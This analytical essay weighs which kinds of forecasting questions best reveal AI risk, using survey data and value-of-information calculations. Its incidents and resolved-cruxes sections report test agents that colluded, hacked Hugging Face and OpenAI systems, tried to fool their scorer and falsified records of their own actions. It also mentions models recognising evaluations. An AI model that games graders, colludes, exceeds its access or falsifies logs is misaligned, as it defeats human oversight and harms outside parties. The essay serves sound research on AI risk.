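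Computing power and investment seem to be the best predictors of what AI will be able to do. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power are predictive because they follow from the economics of hardware, and that investment reflects informed bets by people who stand to lose money. But these quantities are of little use for predicting how dangerous AI will be.

Rival camps also hardly disagree about data-centre capacity. LEAP's median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The superforecasters said 86 and the public 83. The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between the experts and the superforecasters. The International Energy Agency's projection runs from 62 to 108. The actual figure will probably not change either camp's views.

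Spending can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. Some LEAP panellists attribute the building boom to a bubble. If a bubble burst in 2028, revenue could miss its target while the systems already in use stayed as capable and dangerous as before.

Revenue questions are fairly easy to resolve because large companies report their income. The deep learning question leaves some room for dispute, however, because it accepts figures from any one of four market research firms, which may define deep learning differently. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they used for their newest models, so questions about the number of operations usually depend on outsiders' estimates.

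### Dangerous abilities found in tests

At the start of 2025, respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high that year. The median answer was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. A model could get a high rating either by meaningfully helping a beginner or by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat. Epoch AI thinks forecasters went wrong mainly by doubting that a model could meaningfully help a beginner. Many had focused on whether it could help an expert.

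Questions about evaluation findings do well on the first of the four tests, because people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about what evaluators will find. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, a METR finding of dangerous abilities was the strongest crux for both camps. There is also a little evidence that abilities found in evaluations carry over to the real world. OpenAI (2026) said of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face that hacking abilities that had looked theoretical do apply in real settings. One incident can't show how often evaluations and real events agree, but researchers could collect more cases before 2030.

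The weak point is resolution, because the companies that run the tests also decide what follows from them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called Astra had reached "Critical", its highest rating, for cybersecurity risk. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that the company's framework had committed it to pausing development at that point. A forecaster should therefore consider both whether a model will have the ability and whether the company will be willing to accept the consequences of saying so. The same month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company would change the framework, so "Critical" may mean something else by 2028.

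These tests can also produce wrong results when a model recognises them, and their results can seem unrelated to harm when safeguards prevent it. Questions about such tests are still the best kind for changing minds, provided an outside body does the judging.

### Incidents of misbehaviour

McCaslin and colleagues' question about a "power-seeking behavior warning shot" resolves yes if, by 2050, developers try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it has behaved in one of several listed ways. These include hacking, getting around developers' attempts to curtail the system, and taking control of a bank account.

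The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is the closest match so far. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on hacking problems, with its usual safeguards reduced. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given unsolvable problems, and they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

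The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also gained control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents gained nothing from the effort, because the company's scorer didn't include the check they were trying to get past. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

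METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, covered little more than the week from 7 to 13 July, and relied on AI agents to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their investigation did not cover the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

| Wording of the question | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The system cost at least $5 million to develop | OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, without giving a cost | Almost certainly |
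| It hacked autonomously | No person directed the attack on Hugging Face, though OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test | Yes |
| Its developers attempted to disable or destroy it | OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model | Probably |
| They did so after the behaviour | OpenAI says it took these steps following the incident | Yes |

On a literal reading, the answer became yes in July 2026, about 23 years before the deadline. The question's wording accepts disabling as well as destroying, so it is met even though OpenAI kept the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and could switch the model back on. The wording also lists behaviours without mentioning motives, so it doesn't matter that, as METR's findings suggest, the agents were trying to get a better score rather than power.

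A bigger problem is that the answer could easily have been no. If OpenAI had kept the model in research use under tighter controls, the agents would have done the same things, but the question would still be open. The question requires both bad behaviour by an AI, which suggests more risk, and a firm response by its developer, which suggests less. A company that dismisses such an attack is more worrying than one that shuts the model down.

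A hypothetical forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 3% and gives a 20% chance that an expensive AI system will carry out a serious attack by itself in the next few years. Without an attack, her extinction estimate would fall to 1.5%. After an attack, it would rise to 6% if the developer disabled the system and 12% if it didn't, and she thinks the two responses are equally likely.

| Question | Probability of a yes | P(U) after a yes | P(U) after a no | Percent of maximum VOI |
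|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be an attack? | 20% | 9% | 1.5% | 8.9% |
| Will there be an attack, and will the developer disable the system? | 10% | 6% | 2.7% | 1.0% |

Adding the second condition removes almost nine tenths of the information. If an attack happens and the developer does nothing, the question resolves no, and someone who looks only at the answer lowers her estimate from 3% to 2.7%. Someone who reads the news raises hers to 12%. A near miss like this does little harm when the reader is careful, but a lot when an official or a dashboard responds to the answer alone.

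The distant deadline also loses information. In October 2024, 12 people on Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* gave the event a median probability of 70%. The Manifold question of the same name stood at 66% in May 2025. Learning that an event with a 70% chance has happened can raise the probability of anything else by a factor of at most 1.43, so the Metaculus forecasters should have expected to learn little from a yes. But if they had spread the 70% evenly over the years to 2050, they would have given a yes by July 2026 only about a 5% chance, and an event with a 5% chance can raise a probability up to twentyfold. They can therefore learn mostly from the date, which a bare yes doesn't record. Question writers could keep that information by asking for the year, or by setting deadlines in 2026, 2028 and 2030.

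Other incidents would probably raise the same problems, because the companies involved discover most of them and choose which to report. Axios reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests. If a forecasting question is about the number of such incidents, that number could therefore rise because companies looked harder.

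### Harms counted in deaths or losses

LEAP's panellists also estimated the chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031 for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

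Superforecasters in the XPT gave extinction about an eighth of the probability that experts did, yet LEAP's superforecasters are slightly more confident than its experts that AI will cause a disaster that kills 50 people. The two panels aren't the same people, but it appears that someone can expect such a disaster without fearing that AI will kill everyone, so this question is unlikely to narrow the dispute.

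Deaths are at least the right sort of thing to count, and statisticians could try to extrapolate from small tolls to large ones. But the toll also depends on how much people use AI. If use grew tenfold and each use stayed as safe as before, there would be ten times as many accidents, but the chance of an AI takeover might not change.

Cybercrime losses are hard to interpret as a sign of how fast AI is progressing. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025, twice the 2022 figure. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. But the same experts give a one-in-four chance that losses in the rapid scenario will reach $93 billion or more. The uncertainty within that scenario is nearly as large as the difference between the two, so losses of $60 billion would fit either.

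Disputes about cause are also likely. When a power grid fails, an AI model, a careless operator and an old transformer may all have contributed. McCaslin and colleagues' question about a million deaths, which superforecasters rated highest of all, also requires a panel to agree that the world's response cut the chance of a repeat by less than 10%.

### Progress on alignment

Forecasters on two platforms have been forecasting whether OpenAI will announce by 30 June 2027 that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. OpenAI would be judging its own work and could announce success without achieving it, so the answer can change without any change in the risk. Superforecasters expected to learn very little from the question.

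Experts said they learned more from a question that resolves yes if no AI is both generally capable and aligned by 2070. To count as aligned, a system must do well on the best available tests, and a survey of leading AI safety researchers must find the median respondent at least 75% confident that it isn't just pretending to be aligned. This question separates sceptics from worried experts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that sceptics tend to see alignment as an ordinary technical problem, like others that people have solved, so they should expect researchers to become more confident as the technology matures, while worried experts should not.

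Instead of waiting until 2070, a research institute could ask the same researchers the same survey question every year about the most capable model then available, and forecasters could predict the answer for 2028 or 2030. The experts' favourite question would then resolve in the near term. The survey would measure opinion, and the researchers could all be wrong, particularly if they base their confidence on tests that models have learned to recognise. But people rarely dispute what the result of a well-run survey was.

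Some earlier attempts depended on the judgment of even fewer people. One of the interview questions, due in 2027, can resolve yes if the researcher Chris Olah, or a panel he chooses, believes progress in understanding language models has been in the top fifth of the outcomes he expected.

### Responses by companies and governments

LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave a median 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because the question covered only first public releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

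Forecasters interpreted the same responses in opposite ways. Some panellists saw Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as proof that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. Others argued that governments don't need to act when companies restrain themselves.

A government restriction is a sign of danger but also reduces it, and the two effects can largely cancel out. Suppose there is a 30% chance that dangerous models will exist by 2030. If they do, governments restrict a release with probability 60%, and the risk of extinction is 5% with a restriction and 10% without one. If they don't, governments still restrict a release with probability 30%, and the risk is zero. The overall risk is then 2.3% given a restriction and 2.0% given none. Learning whether governments restricted a release barely changes the risk estimate, even though both the danger and the restriction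 matter a great deal in this example.

Companies' own responses require less sacrifice and are harder to interpret. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, the first time it had paused any development over safety concerns, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It told reporters that its new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. A question about whether a leading company would pause training for safety reasons before 2030 would presumably have resolved yes, though a sceptic could fairly object that a two-week pause is a small sacrifice.

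Even so, an official who wants to know whether society will react to warnings can learn that directly from these questions.

### Whether surprises have moved long-run views

LEAP offers a way to check whether people change their long-run views when near-term events surprise them. In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, panellists placed AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level Technological Richter Scale. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The eighth survey repeated the question in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for people who answered both times.

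| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

AI progress had surprised forecasters several times in those nine months, including on the programming benchmark, yet most people barely changed their answers. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. The averages therefore hide many changes in both directions, some of which may come from careless answers.

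The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which cut the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17. People who expected less progress should update more when progress is fast, so this is what sensible updating would look like, but it doesn't show which events caused the change. The scale also measures impact, good or bad, so someone could move from level 7 to level 9 without becoming more worried. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

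The panel's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, gives a rough way to link AI progress to risk. In its slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant by 2030. In its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that the experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. If the risk of catastrophe were 10% in the rapid scenario and 2% otherwise, learning whether that scenario will happen would be worth 7.7% of maximum VOI. If the average risk otherwise were 3%, it would be worth 4.5%. Both figures are higher than any that superforecasters gave McCaslin and colleagues' questions for 2030.

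This calculation mixes medians from different surveys, and the 23% is shaky. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the survey asked panellists to predict what the panel would say about each scenario, not how likely they thought it was. These experts would probably still learn more from whether AI has become as good as the best humans across the board by 2030 than from any one benchmark, although that question would be harder to resolve.

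None of these surveys can show how the break-in at Hugging Face affected anyone. The eighth and ninth closed before July 2026, and the tenth, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about AI's benefits.

### Which published cruxes have resolved

Most of McCaslin and colleagues' questions are due to resolve in 2030 or later, but some can resolve yes earlier, and two seem to have done so already. The judgements in this table are based on comparing the questions' published wording with events up to December 2026.

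| Question | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI from a leading company behaves deceptively | 2030 | Yes on the wording, since August 2026 |
| Developers disable an expensive AI after power-seeking behaviour | 2050 | Yes on a literal reading, since July 2026 |
| AI writes reviews and commercial apps alone, or most top mechanical engineers depend on it | 2026 | Due this month, and open to dispute |
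| OpenAI announces that it has solved superintelligence alignment | June 2027 | Open, and heading for no |
| An evaluator finds that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 2030 | Open |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | Open, and on course |
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting or similar | 2030 | Open |

The deception question can resolve yes in any of three ways. One is that an unintended action by a leading company's AI leads to an inquiry, which reports that the AI acted, or may have acted, deceptively towards its developers. OpenAI asked METR to examine the incident and used its findings in the company's own report. METR found that the agents had worked hard on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and had falsified some of them in about 7% of the transcripts. Fooling the scorer could count as deceiving the developers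 because the scorer was theirs, though one could argue that the agents meant to fool only the scorer.

Experts had given this question 66% and superforecasters 32%, so a yes favours the experts by about 2 to 1. This is some evidence, but it is only one event, and the question was worded loosely enough that careful reading may have helped forecasters as much as insight into AI. A yes could at most triple the average superforecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction, and could raise the average expert's by at most half.

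The crux that both camps valued most, whether a model could keep itself running against determined opposition, is still open. METR's report on the break-in doesn't settle it, because it describes what a large group of agents did when safeguards were low and nobody was trying to stop them. The question due this month is hard to resolve. Two of its three conditions must hold, and one requires somebody to survey the most cited authors in mechanical engineering. The other two depend on whether an AI "solely" wrote a review or an app, which few publishers or companies could prove.

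The last table sets the seven kinds of question against the four tests.

| Kind of question | Rival views predict different answers? | Evidence of a link to the outcome? | Answer can change while the risk doesn't? | Resolves cleanly by 2030? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and contests | On speed, yes; on danger, hardly | Some link to ability, none to catastrophe | Yes, easily | Usually, if the test lasts | Grading forecasters, adjusting timelines |
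| Compute, spending and revenue | Hardly | Fairly good link to ability, none to catastrophe | Yes | Revenue yes, compute by estimate | Adjusting timelines |
| Dangerous abilities found in tests | Yes | A little, and researchers could collect more | Yes, if models recognise tests or safeguards work | Only with an outside judge | Changing minds |
| Incidents of misbehaviour | Somewhat | Plausible story only | Yes, through reporting and companies' reactions | Often disputed | Changing minds, if the wording leaves out the response |
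| Deaths and losses | Hardly | Plausible, with risky extrapolation | Yes, as people use AI more | Slow, with disputes over cause | Tracking ordinary harm |
| Progress on alignment | Yes | Plausible story only | Yes, if developers or models mislead the judges | Not as written; a yearly survey would | Learning what worried experts want to know |
| Responses by companies and governments | Unclear, since a yes can be good or bad news | Plausible story only | Yes | Often, apart from near misses | Forecasting how society will react |
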